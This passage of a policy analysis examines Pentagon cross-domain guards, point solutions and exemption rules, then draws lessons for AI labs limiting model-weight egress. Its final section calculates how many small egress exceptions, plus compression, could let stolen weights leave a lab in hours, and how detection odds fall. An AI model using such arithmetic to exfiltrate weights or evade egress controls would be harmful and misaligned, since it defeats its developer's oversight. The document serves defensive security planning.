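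Commercial ownership can also make security harder to test. DOT&E reported in 2023 that the Defense Department could not independently test how well commercial clouds would survive an attack because its access to them was limited. Mohseni reported that DISA's Citadel uses Amazon's cross-domain product. Malicious code that got through this crossing could reach software that many teams depend on. It is unclear whether the limits on testers' access extended to Amazon's CDS, and the department's main cloud contracts already required independent tests of this kind.

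### The monoculture argument

Consolidation can also reduce the variety of software. Critics of "software monoculture" argue that when many organizations run the same product, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants.

Recent flaws in network equipment other than CDSs show how this happens. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Actions to Mitigate Ivanti Connect Secure* (2025) examines how different parts of the department responded to vulnerabilities in the same remote-access products. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Myte Byte* (March 2026) reported a critical flaw in a Cisco network controller that defense contractors use widely, including for links to military installations. A group working for a foreign state had been exploiting the flaw since 2023.

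Shared flaws violate the model's assumption that each guard's risk is independent. If 800 guards run the same product and the 0.1 percent risk comes entirely from a flaw in it, the chance of finding at least one exploitable guard is 0.1 percent instead of 55 percent, but if the flaw exists, all 800 guards have it. The average number of exploitable guards is 0.8 in both cases. If half the risk comes from the product and half from local mistakes, the chance of at least one exploitable guard is about 33 percent.

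Supporters of standard products can reply that variety gives an attacker more chances. If the fleet uses five products and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is almost 5 percent. That may help an attacker who needs only one way into a network. Variety limits how many guards a single flaw affects, and it protects best in a chain, where an attacker has to defeat several guards in turn.

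Standard products are also easier to test and repair. Government laboratories can examine two products more thoroughly than twenty with the same staff. When someone finds a flaw, one developer can write a fix for everybody. This benefit depends on owners installing the fix promptly, and owners of point solutions may each need officials to approve the change first.

When many commands separately run the same product, one flaw can affect every installation, and each command has to correct its own. The UCDMO's baseline list encouraged this arrangement because it reduced the number of products without limiting the number of installations. Enterprise services avoid part of the problem, since a provider can update a few large systems much faster than hundreds of commands can update their own.

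### What central monitoring can see

Suppose an attacker on NIPRNet is trying to get a malicious document into SIPRNet. The attacker sends three slightly different versions a day to each of forty guards, and every guard blocks them. No alarm sounds, because each guard's owner has set it to go off at ten blocked files from one sender in a day. An analyst who could see all forty logs would find 120 related attempts a day, and could warn the owners before the attacker finds a guard that lets a version through.

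Central monitoring can also help an analyst find a slow leak that looks normal in each guard's log. For example, the analyst might notice several guards suddenly sending more data than usual to the same recipient. The analyst can also see which guards still run a faulty version and whether any have stopped sending records. These comparisons require logs with compatible formats and accurate timestamps, and enough information about each guard's mission to recognize unusual traffic.

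In 2008, the UCDMO listed central auditing, central monitoring and remote administration as needed capabilities. Its successor, NCDSMO, is responsible for developing remote management and monitoring, according to Adam. The White House's 2022 memorandum gave NSA more authority over national security systems and required agencies to inventory their CDSs. Before there were results to report, Rob Joyce, then NSA's cybersecurity director, said he expected the new visibility to help the agency find vulnerabilities, detect attacks and get problems fixed, according to *President Biden Signs Cybersecurity National Security Memorandum*, a page from the Air Force Reserve's 960th Cyberspace Wing.

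Point solutions can also send their logs to a central office, so the military could gain much of the benefit of central monitoring without moving any traffic to shared guards. Enterprise services make monitoring easier because a provider already controls the equipment and its settings.

Some attacks will not be apparent from the logs. If a guard wrongly classifies a malicious document as safe, it records a normal transfer. An attacker who takes control of the guard may be able to falsify its records. The collected logs also become a target, because they show what each guard blocks. Remote administration carries a greater risk, since an attacker who takes control of the central console could change the rules on every guard connected to it. The Cisco flaw affected equipment that performs a similar central role for ordinary networks.

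In 2018, DOT&E recommended centralizing and standardizing attack reporting but advised against relying on defenses at the network boundary. It wanted defenders throughout the networks, with tools and training suited to the systems they protected. For guards, this would mean a central office looks for patterns and people who understand the local mission investigate them.

### What the public record shows

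The same short search, which did not cover news archives, found no public report of a breach traced to a point solution. It also found no public audit or test that reports how often guards fail.

Officials have tested guards but kept the findings classified. DOT&E included cross-domain solutions (CDSs) in one of its two classified reports in 2017 and sponsored a classified CDS assessment in fiscal year 2018. In fiscal year 2023, it reviewed how the Defense Department was using CDSs and decided that their ability to survive cyberattacks needed further evaluation. It then placed them under its oversight to ensure "rigorous testing and full awareness of the operational state" of the equipment. That decision suggests that the existing testing was inadequate but does not show that any guard had failed. The search did not cover DOT&E's next two annual reports, which may describe the results.

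The lack of a known breach could mean that guards are hard to defeat. According to Adam, a CDS allows few services through and does not forward network traffic directly. Attackers may also have found easier routes, or breaches may have gone undetected or undisclosed. That last possibility is plausible because attackers could exploit the Cisco controller for years before the public warning.

Manufacturers and security companies publish some flaws in related products. Arbit, which makes data diodes, warned that some versions of the software on a server used with its diode might be vulnerable, and offered an upgrade. Halo Security's *DataDiodeX Path Traversal Vulnerability* describes a flaw in another company's diode product that could give an attacker access to restricted directories. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. Both flaws were in software, so a diode's one-way hardware cannot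 fix them. Neither notice says whether the US military uses the product.

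## How has the Pentagon tried to stop new point solutions, and has it worked?

Since 2008 the Pentagon has gone from offering shared cross-domain services to requiring them. In October 2018 it suspended new point solutions, except in some categories and in cases that officials approve individually. The public rules and briefings don't give the number of exemptions granted, requests refused or guards retired, so they can't show whether the suspension reduced how many point solutions are in use. Officials were still pressing organizations to give up their own guards in 2024.

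### The 2008 plan

By 2008 the UCDMO had shortened its product list, but a command could still buy a listed product for itself. Bailey told GCN that her office planned to deploy those products through three enterprise providers. DISA would run one service, the Defense Intelligence Agency another, and a third would serve the intelligence agencies. Customers would use these services instead of "the legacy method of implementing their own point solutions". DISA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had already begun deploying equipment and had several customers.

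The UCDMO had also finished the first phase of a study with the Air Force, the Navy and DISA on whether shared services could carry weather data between domains. Weather data is a promising candidate because many commands need similar forecasts in similar formats.

The plan depended on persuading the military services and agencies. Bailey's office recommended that each set up its own cross-domain office, and she described culture as one of the most significant barriers. Organizations that had traditionally not shared were only beginning to work together.

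The plan did not stop organizations from installing more Radiant Mercury guards between 2009 and 2012, although some of these may have been in enterprise providers' data centers.

### Enterprise services first

According to DISA, a January 2012 instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff directs organizations to use point solutions only when enterprise services do not meet mission needs. The Department of Defense adopted the same order of preference in its 2015 policy, DoD Instruction 8540.01. If no enterprise service or enterprise-hosted CDS could meet its needs, an organization could consider sharing another CDS already in operation, installing a baseline product of its own or developing new technology.

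The department expected exceptions for exercises, research and testing, simulations, tactical units, and data passing from sensors to weapons. An organization that wanted an exception had to submit an evaluation showing that no enterprise service could meet its requirement.

The 2015 policy also covered existing guards, but officials would consider moving their traffic only on certain occasions, such as a periodic review, a major upgrade, a decline in the guard's security, or the product's addition to the sunset list. If senior officials then directed a move, the owner had to write a transition plan and report any shortage of resources.

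This left organizations considerable room to acquire or keep their own guards. An organization that wanted its own guard supplied the evaluation, although the approval boards could question it. The department set no general deadline for moving from existing guards to an enterprise service. It required the move only when an enterprise service was already authorized to carry the organization's data, so a command with an unusual data type or filter could often keep its guard.

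### From the UCDMO to the NCDSMO

The office in charge changed twice. In March 2014 defense and intelligence officials turned the UCDMO into the Unified Cross Domain Services Management Office (UCDSMO), which was responsible for cross-domain requirements and engineering. NSA's NCDSMO began operating in 2017 and formally replaced the UCDSMO on 15 February 2019, according to Adam. DISA says one purpose of that change was to speed up progress towards enterprise services.

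The UCDMO had relied on the backing of two chief information officers, whereas the NCDSMO works under a presidential directive that makes NSA responsible for the security of the government's most sensitive systems. According to Adam, the NCDSMO is now the principal adviser on CDSs to the owners of those systems. It advises organizations against building their own guards and also controls the tests that those guards would have to pass.

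### Raise the Bar

Raise the Bar is the NCDSMO's strategy and set of security requirements for how developers design and test CDSs and how owners install and use them. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, it applies to all CDSs that protect US classified information or are sold for export. The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) dates a revised version of the strategy to November 2017 and describes some earlier CDSs as deficient in their development, deployment and use.

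The NCDSMO updates the requirements every year to deal with new threats and newly discovered flaws. It keeps the detailed documents on restricted government websites, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the requirements are. The Army refers its CDS owners to a restricted 2023 emergency directive on reducing the risk from CDSs for "Internet Accessible Networks", which suggests officials had a specific concern about those connections.

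Raise the Bar makes each guard more expensive to own, but it does not cap their number. The cost rises because the equipment has to keep up with changing requirements. The owner of a point solution pays all of that cost, which a provider could spread over many customers.

Raise the Bar's requirements probably discourage organizations mainly from building their own products. Adam warns that developing a new CDS takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, but he tells program managers that an existing product will most likely meet their needs, either as sold or with a new rule set. An organization can therefore satisfy the requirements by buying a modern guard and installing it in its own server room.

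### The 2018 suspension

On 10 October 2018, the Defense Department's chief information officer and its under secretary for acquisition and sustainment suspended the purchase and implementation of new point solutions. According to DISA, they also told organizations to use enterprise services as much as possible. Under the 2015 policy, an organization had to show why it needed its own guard. The suspension made refusal the default, and it applied to the purchase as well as the later approval to operate.

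The two officials also covered changes to existing point solutions. Under DISA's 2023 procedures, an owner who wants to upgrade a guard or add a channel may have to complete the same questionnaire used for new guards, and may also need an exemption.

In June 2019, almost eight months after the suspension began, the department's risk committee approved the NCDSMO's detailed guidance on how to apply it. The original memorandum already outlined an exemption process, so officials may have approved some guards in the meantime, but the public documents do not show how many.

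### One request through the exemption process

Suppose a headquarters wants its own guard to release maintenance reports from SIPRNet to contractors on NIPRNet. Its staff complete a questionnaire with help from their service or agency's Cross Domain Support Element. The questionnaire includes the official criteria for a point solution and for tactical equipment. A colonel or civilian of equivalent grade signs it.

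The support element reviews the questionnaire and decides that the guard is not tactical. It sends the questionnaire to the relevant enterprise providers, and each one states whether it can carry the reports. If a provider can and the headquarters accepts, the suspension requires no further paperwork, and the request goes to the approval boards as a requirement for an enterprise service.

If no provider can carry the reports, or the headquarters declines an offer, the support element checks the proposed guard against the criteria for a point solution. A guard that does not meet them needs a correction plan. The headquarters may also have to plan a later move to a provider, or declare that it will justify to the risk committee why it should not move.

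The support element sends these documents to the NCDSMO, which decides whether the headquarters needs an exemption memorandum. The NCDSMO may require one if the headquarters is not using a provider or if the plan to correct the guard's shortcomings does not fit the Raise the Bar schedule.

The headquarters' program manager signs the memorandum. The support element and the NCDSMO each add a signed recommendation, and a general, admiral or senior civilian executive then signs for the service or agency. The technical board and the DSAWG review the case, and the risk committee makes the final decision.

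The senior signature should discourage trivial requests, but a general whose mission depends on the data has good reason to sign. The support element usually works for the same service or agency as the headquarters, so independent scrutiny has to come mainly from the NCDSMO and the boards. The NCDSMO can only make a recommendation in this process, and a strong operational argument could persuade the risk committee to overrule it.

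### Requests that need no memorandum

DISA lists four kinds of CDS that can normally go ahead without an exemption memorandum:

| Case | What it covers | Reason for sparing it |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Equipment in combat vehicles, or where ground communications are impossible, unreliable or unlikely to survive | The user may be unable to reach a provider |
| Access | Equipment that lets one person view several domains | It transfers no user data between the domains |
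| Minimal community impact | Isolated networks, some links between networks of the same classification, satellite-positioning and time signals, and one-way security taps | A failure would pose little risk to other users of the shared networks |
| No provider able to serve | Data flows that no enterprise provider can carry | The mission would otherwise have no approved crossing |

DISA defines the minimal-impact category by its low risk. The reasons given for the access and no-provider cases are inferred from how those cases work.

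Some of these cases still require extra paperwork. For example, an access CDS that runs on a central server needs the questionnaire, and an organization that no provider can serve may need a memorandum if its proposed guard does not meet the criteria for a point solution.

All four also need approval to operate, but DISA's guide is inconsistent about who gives it. One passage says a new point solution goes to the risk committee only if it needs an exemption. Another requires every new point solution to go there unless it is an access or minimal-impact CDS, so tactical guards and flows that no provider can carry would have to go too.

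The suspension therefore applies most strictly to transfer and multilevel guards in ordinary offices and data centers. Even if it worked as intended, the total number of CDSs could rise, and access CDSs, which Adam identifies as the most numerous type, could account for the whole increase.

The no-provider case depends heavily on what the providers offer. A provider may turn down an unusual data flow because adapting its system would take too much work, and an organization that wants its own guard could describe its needs so narrowly that no provider can meet them. The NCDSMO could track these refusals to learn which capabilities the shared services lack, but the public documents do not show whether it does.

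### Where links are unreliable

The argument for local guards is strongest in vehicles, aircraft and ships. Adam notes that tactical cross-domain solutions operate with limited communications and tight limits on size, weight, power and cooling. A security domain can be as small as the control network inside a single vehicle.

Suppose an armored vehicle has an unclassified network for its engine and a Secret network for its battle map. A small guard inside the vehicle can pass an engine fault report from one network to the other almost immediately. If the report had to travel by satellite to a provider's data center and back, an enemy could keep it from the crew by jamming the link.

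A local guard has its own risks, because an enemy may capture the vehicle. Adam says tactical CDSs need active protection against tampering and measures to stop their electromagnetic emissions from revealing information. Identical guards in vehicles of one type can share a repeatable authorization. The U.S. Army keeps a single record for that authorization, including the number of copies in operation.

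Other cases are harder to classify, such as a field headquarters whose satellite link works on most days but fails in bad weather or under attack. According to DISA, the support element decides whether a guard in such a case "meets the tactical intent". The support element has to notify the NCDSMO two weeks before asking the technical board for a decision, but does not have to wait for a reply. If the guard does not yet meet every tactical criterion, the program manager can submit a plan to meet the rest later.

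This may be the easiest way to keep a two-way guard out of the exemption process. A support element that interprets "tactical" broadly could let many local guards through without asking a provider. The boards would still see each request, but would have only the organization's own account of how unreliable its links were.

### Disks instead of guards

Limiting guards does not reduce the need to move data. Koelsch blames programs for leaving crossings out of their designs and thinks the resulting shortfalls give commanders "no reasonable choice" but to break the transfer rules.

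Koelsch's account implies that staff will carry more data on disks where networks lack built-in crossings, but not that every program should have its own guard. He wants designers to include cross-domain exchanges from the start and to plan for enterprise services as DISA and the defense intelligence community provide them. In the meantime, he would expand systems that already work across domains.

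The approval rules may also favor disks. The Department of Defense lets an organization's own authorizing official approve moving data between domains on removable media, or delegate the decision to a colonel. The organization does not need an answer from a provider, a recommendation from the NCDSMO or a decision by the risk committee, although only designated people may make the transfers, and they must mark and account for the media.

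A headquarters that cannot get an exemption for a guard may therefore find it much easier to get permission to use disks. If it uses them, DISA's inventory of CDSs will not include the new route. Disks are poorly suited to continuous data such as vehicle positions, so this substitution is more likely for documents and software. The public rules and briefings do not show whether disk transfers increased after 2018.

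### The Army's rules

The Army's policies show how one service has applied the limits. Searches did not find the Army's own copies of the 2024 and 2025 policies, but an unofficial website reproduces the texts. Trade-press reports confirm the main points of the 2025 policy.

In 2024 the U.S. Army called using an enterprise provider "preferred". An organization that needs a separate guard may seek an exemption through the Army's chief information security officer, provided the product is on the NCDSMO's list. The organization may not buy the equipment until it has department-level approval.

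The Army took a stricter approach to cross-domain services in commercial clouds. On 17 January 2025, its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said a policy was ready and awaiting legal review, according to MeriTalk's *Army CIO Says CDS as a Service in Cloud Coming Next Week*. ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* reported that he issued it on 31 January.

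Under the 2025 policy, an organization must show that the Enterprise Cloud Management Agency cannot meet its needs before it can seek a waiver to use another supplier. If it uses another cloud service without permission, the Army can immediately withdraw its network's authorization to operate.

The U.S. Army excluded on-premises and tactical equipment from this policy. It may stop units from acquiring dozens of separate cloud cross-domain solutions, but it does not remove the guards already in their server rooms.

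### What has changed since the suspension

The Pentagon has changed its procedures and expanded the shared services. Cloud companies under government contract now operate enterprise services alongside DISA, according to Adam, and the risk committee has approved a shorter procedure for adding customers. The public documents do not report how many point solutions these changes replaced.

The best published example of consolidation is the shrinking of the ISSE fleet, but that predates the 2018 memorandum, so the suspension did not cause it. Organizations can therefore merge guards when a suitable shared version exists, even without a ban on new ones.

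In February 2024 Adam reported a "strong push" by authorizing officials to move point solutions to enterprise providers and so reduce long-term security and maintenance costs. He used the same words in October 2024, six years after the suspension. His briefings show that point solutions were still in use, but he does not say how many organizations had moved to enterprise providers.

In its January 2025 policy, the U.S. Army described its cross-domain infrastructure as still "bifurcated and not standardized" and said existing processes had weakened its ability to approve and deliver enterprise CDSs quickly. Garciga was justifying a new policy and had a reason to emphasize the problems. Even so, the policy is an official acknowledgment that earlier limits had not produced a uniform system in the Army.

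The main policy and office were still in place in 2026. In July, the chief information officer of what the government now calls the Department of War (DoW CIO) still listed the 2015 policy, renumbered as DoWI 8540.01. In August, NSA still described the NCDSMO as the government's focal point for cross-domain work. Neither source shows whether the 2018 suspension remains in force or whether officials have changed the exemption process since DISA's 2023 guide.

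### Could exemptions rebuild the problem?

Exemptions could rebuild the problem if officials approve new guards as fast as owners retire old ones. Suppose that officials approve e new guards each year and that owners retire a fraction r of the fleet. If there are N guards this year, next year there will be

N(1 − r) + e.

The fleet stops changing when the number retired, rN, equals the number approved, e. In the long run it therefore settles at e/r.

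Suppose there are 400 guards when the suspension begins, and owners retire 10 percent of the fleet each year. These numbers are purely illustrative:

| New guards approved each year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 236 | 139 | 0 |
| 20 | 318 | 270 | 200 |
| 40 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

In this example, forty exemptions a year would be enough to keep the fleet at its original size indefinitely. That number might seem modest for an organization as large as the Defense Department, and each exemption might have a good justification.

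The current rules give officials ways to speed up retirement. Owners must renew their approval at least every three years, and an exemption may come with a plan to move to a provider. DISA's annual review procedure also appears to call for such a plan when a provider says it can meet the requirement. If officials enforced those plans, and owners retired 20 percent of the fleet each year while adding 20 new guards, the fleet would eventually level off at 100 guards instead of 200.

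## What can an AI lab learn from this about exceptions to its egress limits?

An AI lab that limits how much data can leave its protected computers also needs to limit the combined capacity of the exceptions it grants. Twenty small exceptions can together let a whole model out in days, even if each alone would take months. The military's experience with point solutions suggests how a lab could lose track of such exceptions. Most of the remedies drawn from that experience are inferences, though, because labs have published very little about how they manage their exceptions.

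### Why the size of the weights helps the defender

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, which determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's monitoring or safeguards. RAND, a US research organization, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief avoids nearly all the cost of building the model. Reproducing the weights would require the training data, the algorithms and an enormous amount of computing, whereas running a stolen copy costs comparatively little.

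The weights of the most advanced models are also very large. RAND put their size in the terabytes (trillions of bytes) and expected it to grow. A lab can therefore slow the theft of weights by limiting egress, the flow of data out of the computers that hold them. A limit on volume would do nothing to protect a secret document on SIPRNet, which may take up only a few kilobytes.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reason in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. A slow theft gives the lab more time to notice, and if it takes years, the thief may end up with an outdated model.

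An egress exception lets one data flow leave the protected environment outside the standard limits. For example, a lab might allow only answers to customers to leave the servers that hold its weights. If it then lets one research team send measurements from a training run to an outside analysis service, and another send crash reports to a hardware manufacturer, it has two exceptions. Each resembles a point solution because it serves one team's purpose and has its own rules.

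### What Anthropic has said about its controls

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025 as part of a stricter set of protections for a new model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits "preliminary" and more experimental than the other new controls. Anthropic's security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests that someone is stealing the model's weights. The company expected to lower the limits until a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before being noticed. It also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

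Anthropic designed these protections mainly against criminals, corporate spies and less sophisticated insiders. It excluded state programs that specifically target the company, as well as insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights.

In a shorter post on the same controls, Anthropic reported that limiting outgoing data also helped its staff detect and respond to attacks, because they first had to understand how data was leaving the company's internal systems.

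Under a separate control, an Anthropic employee who wants access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic does not say whether it applies the same rules to egress exceptions.

The company acknowledges that its controls have exceptions, and its planned improvements include "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and better metrics on whether staff resolve them promptly. These plans cover its security controls in general, including more than 100 new ones, so it is unclear how many of the exceptions concern egress.

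Neither Anthropic document gives a count of exceptions. The search did not cover other labs' security documents, so another lab may have published one. Any count would need a definition, just as a count of cross-domain solutions does. One exception could cover a single connection or everything a team sends to an outside supplier.

### From RAND's security levels to a draft standard

RAND based its 2024 recommendations partly on interviews with 32 experts. It defined five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Controls on outgoing data get stricter at each level. At SL2, a lab keeps its copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. At SL3, authorized users can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits the output rate.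 At SL5, weights that are not serving customers stay on a completely isolated network, with strict limits on any outside connection.

RAND reports "heated debate" among the experts over limits on output rates. Some considered the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate users.

A rough calculation shows why they could disagree. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) considers a service with about 100 million daily users, each receiving about ten pages of text. That is roughly 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of a one-terabyte model. A lab with that many users could not keep even one day's output below the size of the weights unless it compressed the answers.

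Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, show that compression can help. Their best lossless method reduced chatbot text to about 9 percent of its usual encoded size, half the size a similar method had achieved. Even with that compression, the service in the example would send up to about 270 gigabytes a day. But an attacker would have difficulty using much of that traffic unnoticed. Greenblatt (2024) argues in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that an attacker who needs a substantial share of the traffic faces a serious obstacle, even if the lab can't set its total limit low enough to prevent theft.

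Rinberg and colleagues also propose a more extreme design, in which the larger, most capable model sends out only yes-or-no answers to questions from a smaller "gateway" model, which writes the full response. On problems that the larger model could solve and the smaller one could not, ten answers, or ten bits of data, allowed the smaller model to solve 23 to 72 percent on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. On the easier tests, the smaller model often did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from checking its work. The design remains far from a general replacement for direct access to the larger model.

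Several organizations have built on RAND's levels. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach the highest, SL5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines gaps in the standards for data centers that train advanced models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from labs, data-center operators, chip suppliers and elsewhere were working on a technical standard for SL5.

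*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), the task force's first draft, would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a larger network that has no outside connection. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent theft even if the other protections fail. Staff would have to carry any larger transfer on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

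Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, although according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it. The draft is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so it is not evidence of what labs do now.

### How twenty small exceptions become one large one

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. Its weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending them out through an exception limited to 1 megabit (one million bits) per second would take eight million seconds, or about 93 days. An attacker who could use 20 such exceptions at once would need less than five days.

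In general, the time in seconds is

T = 8S / (c × n × r),

where S is the size of the weights in bytes, c is how many times smaller the attacker can make them, n is the number of exceptions, and r is the limit on each in bits per second. A lab that fixes r but lets n grow has not limited the total.

Compression makes the problem worse. Brown and colleagues estimate that attackers could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller if they were willing to do extra work afterwards to restore the model. They measure this from weights stored at two bytes per parameter. For the one-byte model in this example, the equivalent reductions are 8 and 50 times:

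| Data that has to leave | One exception | 20 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte (uncompressed) | 93 days | 4.6 days |
| 125 gigabytes (8 times smaller) | 12 days | 14 hours |
| 20 gigabytes (50 times smaller) | 1.9 days | 2.2 hours |

The last row is the least certain. Brown and colleagues tested the performance of only two small compressed models, the larger of which had seven billion parameters. The smaller model lost little accuracy at roughly 16-fold compression. The larger lost more than nine percentage points on a standard knowledge test at about sevenfold compression, though less work had gone into restoring its accuracy. They have some evidence that very large models compress better, but they did not fully test such models after compression.

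A thief may also not need all the weights. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. If so, a lab that stops the transfer after 60 days prevents most of the harm, even though about 65 percent of the uncompressed weights have left. But if a thief could rebuild the rest at an acceptable cost, the lab would have to stop the transfer much earlier.

A faster transfer is also less likely to be detected. Brown and colleagues use an illustrative 0.1 percent chance per day that the lab notices the theft. At that rate, the lab would have about a 9 percent chance of catching a 93-day transfer but only a 0.5 percent chance of catching one that took 4.6 days. They don't account for the possibility that a busier attacker is easier to notice. But with 20 exceptions, the attacker can stay within the limit on each one, so only someone who monitors the total would see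 the increase.

The twentyfold increase is the worst case, because the attacker has to reach every exception to get it. If all 20 start from the same servers, controlling those servers might be enough to use them all. If they start from separate systems with separate accounts, the attacker has to break into more systems and move the weights to each one before sending them out.

The person who reviews the next request will see little danger in it, because a 21st exception shortens the uncompressed transfer only from 4.6 days to 4.4. Pentagon officials faced the same difficulty with each additional guard.

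### How the military's costs could reappear at a lab

The owner of a guard has to get each installation approved separately. At a lab, 20 teams might each ask to send similar logs to the same outside service. If the security staff review these requests separately, they have to answer the same questions 20 times, and each team has to wait. An exception needs no laboratory test or hardware, so each review should take much less work than a guard's, but a lab may receive many more requests.

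Two teams' exceptions might follow different rules, with one team removing customers' text from its logs before sending them and the other sending it in full. Two exceptions could also release information that is harmless separately but sensitive in combination, as two guards can. For example, a supplier might receive the start and finish times of training runs under one team's exception and the number of chips in use under another's. It could then estimate how much computing the lab used for a new model, although neither team intended to disclose that.

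Even a neglected guard comes with support fees and annual reviews, and its hardware eventually fails. Each of these reminds someone that it exists. An egress exception may be just a line in a network configuration, so it can stay open unnoticed after the project ends and the engineer who requested it leaves.

Exceptions can form a chain that opens a path nobody noticed. One might let data move from the weight servers to a general research cluster, and another might let the cluster send large files to a university. Together they would let weights reach the university, though the person who approved the second may have assumed that the cluster never holds weights. The cascade problem between guards on military networks has the same structure.

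Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar weakness inside AI chips, where an attacker can combine individually authorized operations to get data out. They report that current products have no mechanism to prevent this.

### Practices that follow

The comparison suggests six practices for a lab. Only the total budget comes close to a direct recommendation in the sources on AI security:

| Practice | Closest support | What is inferred |
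|---|---|---|
| One register of all exceptions | RAND includes a general risk register in SL3 | Listing every egress exception in one place |
| A named owner | Anthropic assigns teams to critical parts of its code | Making one person answerable for each exception |
| A stated purpose | Anthropic requires a justification for access to weights | Requiring one for each outgoing flow |
| An expiry date | Anthropic's permissions for access to weights expire automatically | Applying the same rule to egress |
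| A total budget | Greenblatt suggests a limit on total uploads; Thiergart and colleagues require a physical limit at the enclave boundary | Counting all exceptions against it |
| A shared gateway as the default | The Pentagon prefers enterprise services to point solutions | Applying that preference to a lab |

A team might want to send 2 gigabytes of training measurements a day to an outside analysis service for six weeks. The register would record the owner, purpose, destination, data format, expiry date and expected total (84 gigabytes). A reviewer could then see whether another team already sends similar data to the same service. If so, the new team could use the same connection and filters.

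The reviewer would also check the budget. Suppose the lab believes that a thief would need at least 125 gigabytes to reconstruct a useful model, so it sets a budget of 50 gigabytes for all exceptions combined over the period in which the model is worth stealing. The team's request is too large, so the team sends a 200-megabyte summary each day instead, for a total of 8.4 gigabytes. If the lab later learns that a thief would need only 20 gigabytes, it has to reduce the budget.

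A budget that exists only in the register would not stop an attacker. RAND's SL4 and the draft standard both call for physical enforcement of output limits. If all 20 exceptions shared one link with a hard limit of 1 megabit per second, an attacker would again need 93 days to send out the uncompressed weights. With all the teams sending at once, each would average only 50 kilobits per second, so the lab would have to decide which flows mattered most.

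A limit per second also doesn't limit the total. An exception of 1 megabit per second allows almost 11 gigabytes to leave every day. Greenblatt's proposal concerns the total amount uploaded. A monthly allowance falls between the two, because it prevents a fast theft but not one spread over many months.

Expiry dates limit how many exceptions accumulate. If a lab approves five a week and each lasts a year, it will eventually have about 260 open at once. If each lasts 30 days, it will have about 21. At 1 megabit per second each, 260 exceptions could carry the uncompressed weights out of the lab in less than nine hours, while 21 would need more than four days. Expiry dates don't help if the lab renews exceptions without reconsidering whether they are still needed, a problem the Pentagon also has with its exemptions from the 2018 suspension.

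The register should also include physical media. One drive holding the weights carries as much data as a 1-megabit-per-second exception does in 93 days. Encryption protects the data on a stolen drive, but not from someone who also has the key. Under the draft standard, staff would use such media for every transfer above the bandwidth limit, so a register that covered only network connections would miss the largest transfers.

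A shared gateway lets the security team filter traffic and measure total egress in one place. It also concentrates traffic, as the Pentagon's enterprise services do, so the lab would need a spare and would have to protect the gateway especially well. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends several controls that a gateway could apply, including rate limits, content quotas and enforced formats on every outgoing channel.

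The same paper recommends that an inference server, which runs a model to answer users, send a message only in response to an incoming request. Many exceptions could not meet this rule because they cover traffic, such as logs and crash reports, that is not sent in response to a request. That traffic would therefore need closer monitoring than ordinary customer traffic.

A lab can test whether the practices work. RAND's measures for SL4 include automated and manual attempts to steal the weights. A test team could try to move a harmless file the size of the weights through every open exception at once and record how much gets out before anyone reacts. Testing each exception separately would not show how much could get out through all of them together.

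### Where the comparison breaks down

A lab can get substantial protection for its model weights from a simple bandwidth limit, which works without inspecting content because the weights are so large. The same limit would be nearly useless between SIPRNet and NIPRNet, where one sentence can reveal a military secret, so a guard there has to inspect the content it releases.

This advantage applies only to the weights. RAND has since extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the ideas and techniques that make a model work well. These can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, so they are much more like military secrets. An exception too slow to threaten the weights could leak a valuable training method in a second. A lab that wants to protect such methods still has to inspect what it sends out.

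Labs also have an organizational advantage over the Pentagon, which had to persuade separate services and agencies to give up equipment they had bought with their own budgets. A lab has a single management that can order every team to use a gateway and can change the network in weeks. Its control is more limited when outside companies also run its models. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent security controls, but its staff may not be able to see or close a partner's exceptions as easily as their own.

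A lab under a single management can approve its own exceptions. On the military's shared networks, an official who accepts the local risk of a guard cannot make the final decision for everyone else. Under the draft SL5 standard, by contrast, the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility. Either may be reluctant to refuse an exception that the company's leaders consider essential to a new model. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team with the power to resist such pressure, but the team would still work for the lab. An outside reviewer with access to the register and the measured totals would more closely resemble the Pentagon's approval boards.

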